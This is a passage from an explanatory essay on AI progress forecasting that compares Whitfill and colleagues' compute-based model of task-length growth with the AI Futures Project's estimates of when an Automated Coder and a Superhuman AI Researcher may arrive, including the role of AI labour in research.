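Relying on OpenAI's record is a smaller problem for the arithmetic. If OpenAI's compute had actually grown 4× a year instead of 3.3×, a slowdown to 2× would lengthen the doubling time for task length from seven months to 14, instead of 12. But because compute and task length both rose steadily, data from one firm cannot show whether the growth in compute caused the growth in task length.

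#### AI systems that do research

The model's most important omission is AI labour. An AI system that could do a researcher's job would not speed up progress in the model unless the firm also ran more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods fast enough to accelerate progress without more chips. They consider their forecast valid only until such a process begins.

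Their version with human labour gives an idea of how much AI labour could matter. With compute growth of 3.3× a year, research labour would have to grow about 5.5× a year, instead of 1.6×, to offset a halving of compute growth. No firm could hire people that fast, but AI labour might grow at that rate. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Such self-reports probably overstate the effect, and the calculation assumes labour can substitute fairly easily for experiments, an assumption researchers still dispute.

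METR's study of Anthropic provides stronger evidence against leaving out AI labour. Capability growth there rose 1.9-fold without faster growth in training compute, which the model could explain only through experimental compute. If λ/β is 0.95 and compute had been growing 3.3× a year, experimental compute would have had to start growing about 30× a year. But Anthropic's spending on research, training and its own use of Claude grew about 4.9× in the year to the first half of 2026. So either AI labour contributed a great deal or something else made each experiment more productive.

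Other estimates of AI's contribution are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering work by 1.6× but AI progress as a whole by only 1.15× to 1.2×. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and better methods account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. With an overall speed-up that small, the compute rule would be a reasonable approximation.

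### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project originally set out to forecast when an AI company would develop an Automated Coder, a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its model estimates how much effective compute this requires and when a company will have that much.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Later models by Tom Davidson and Epoch AI added a feedback loop in which AI gradually takes over research tasks, which brings the date forward.

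The AI Futures model includes such a loop. Compute trends, human labour and AI's own contribution to research all affect the growth of effective compute. With the same compute budget, it can therefore predict accelerating progress where Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts a constant rate. AI 2027 illustrates the difference. Dean assumed that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4× a year, almost exactly OpenAI's past rate. He also expected that by 2027 the company would need only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers and another 35 percent for their experiments.

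#### Three ways to set the target

In August 2026, the Project began using three methods to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they were dissatisfied with relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows which horizon is long enough. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement from a three-year horizon at 80 percent success to a one-year horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

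Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons grow faster than a power law as effective compute rises. If horizons do grow faster, each doubling needs a smaller percentage increase in effective compute than the last, and a compute slowdown causes a shorter delay than Whitfill and colleagues' rule predicts.

The authors' preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2× in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20×. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching 20× uplift in May 2028. This version uses no compute figures, but the full model adjusts the path for changes in compute, hiring and automation.

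The third method uses revenue. The Project treats the leading AI developer's annualized revenue as an exponential function of its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimates how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so at the recent pace of 15 points a year, it grows tenfold a year. If a compute slowdown cut the pace to 10 points a year, revenue growth would fall to about 4.6× a year. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow anyway and use a median of 5× to 7× a year.

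This method uses revenue as an imperfect measure of capability, even though revenue also helps pay for more chips. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, as more customers adopted them. It also suggests that coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025 and set off a temporary surge in revenue, as ChatGPT did earlier. In either case, a forecaster who attributed all of the revenue growth to ECI gains would overestimate how much revenue later gains will bring in.

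The model's compute figures are older than its other inputs. Lifland and colleagues had not updated them since December 2025, although Halstead had since come to expect higher spending on data centers. The August version did correct how the model uses compute. Earlier versions applied new methods without requiring the company to train an AI model with them. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* explains that this underestimates the effect of a compute cut because it is like assuming that a new method can upgrade training runs that finished years ago. The August version instead simulates the leading company's training run, which makes very rapid acceleration less likely.

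#### How the forecasts differ

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All three forecasters assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as technically possible. Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

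These dates are hard to compare directly with Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, which is for task lengths. Kokotajlo's requirement of a one-year horizon at 80 percent success is about six doublings beyond a one-month horizon at 50 percent. If AI systems reached the one-month horizon in 2033, as Whitfill and colleagues projected, and horizons then doubled every 12 months, they would meet Kokotajlo's requirement around 2039. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, as of April 2026, was mid-2028, roughly 11 years earlier. The gap comes partly from newer data showing faster horizon growth, partly from OpenAI's older spending plan and partly from AI labour.

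The Project moved its dates again in November, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This fits METR's estimates, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, an effect this large by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance.

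All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7× figure, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2× in May 2026 gave a later date, because in most runs that reached 1.7× by November, AI's contribution grew faster than those two figures imply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

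The revision shows that the Project's near-term forecast depends little on compute plans. Its dates moved by up to several years within three months because of new evidence about AI labour at a single company, much of which outsiders cannot examine. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that shorter timelines are warranted but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He argues that past observations are noisy and that small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the predicted date.
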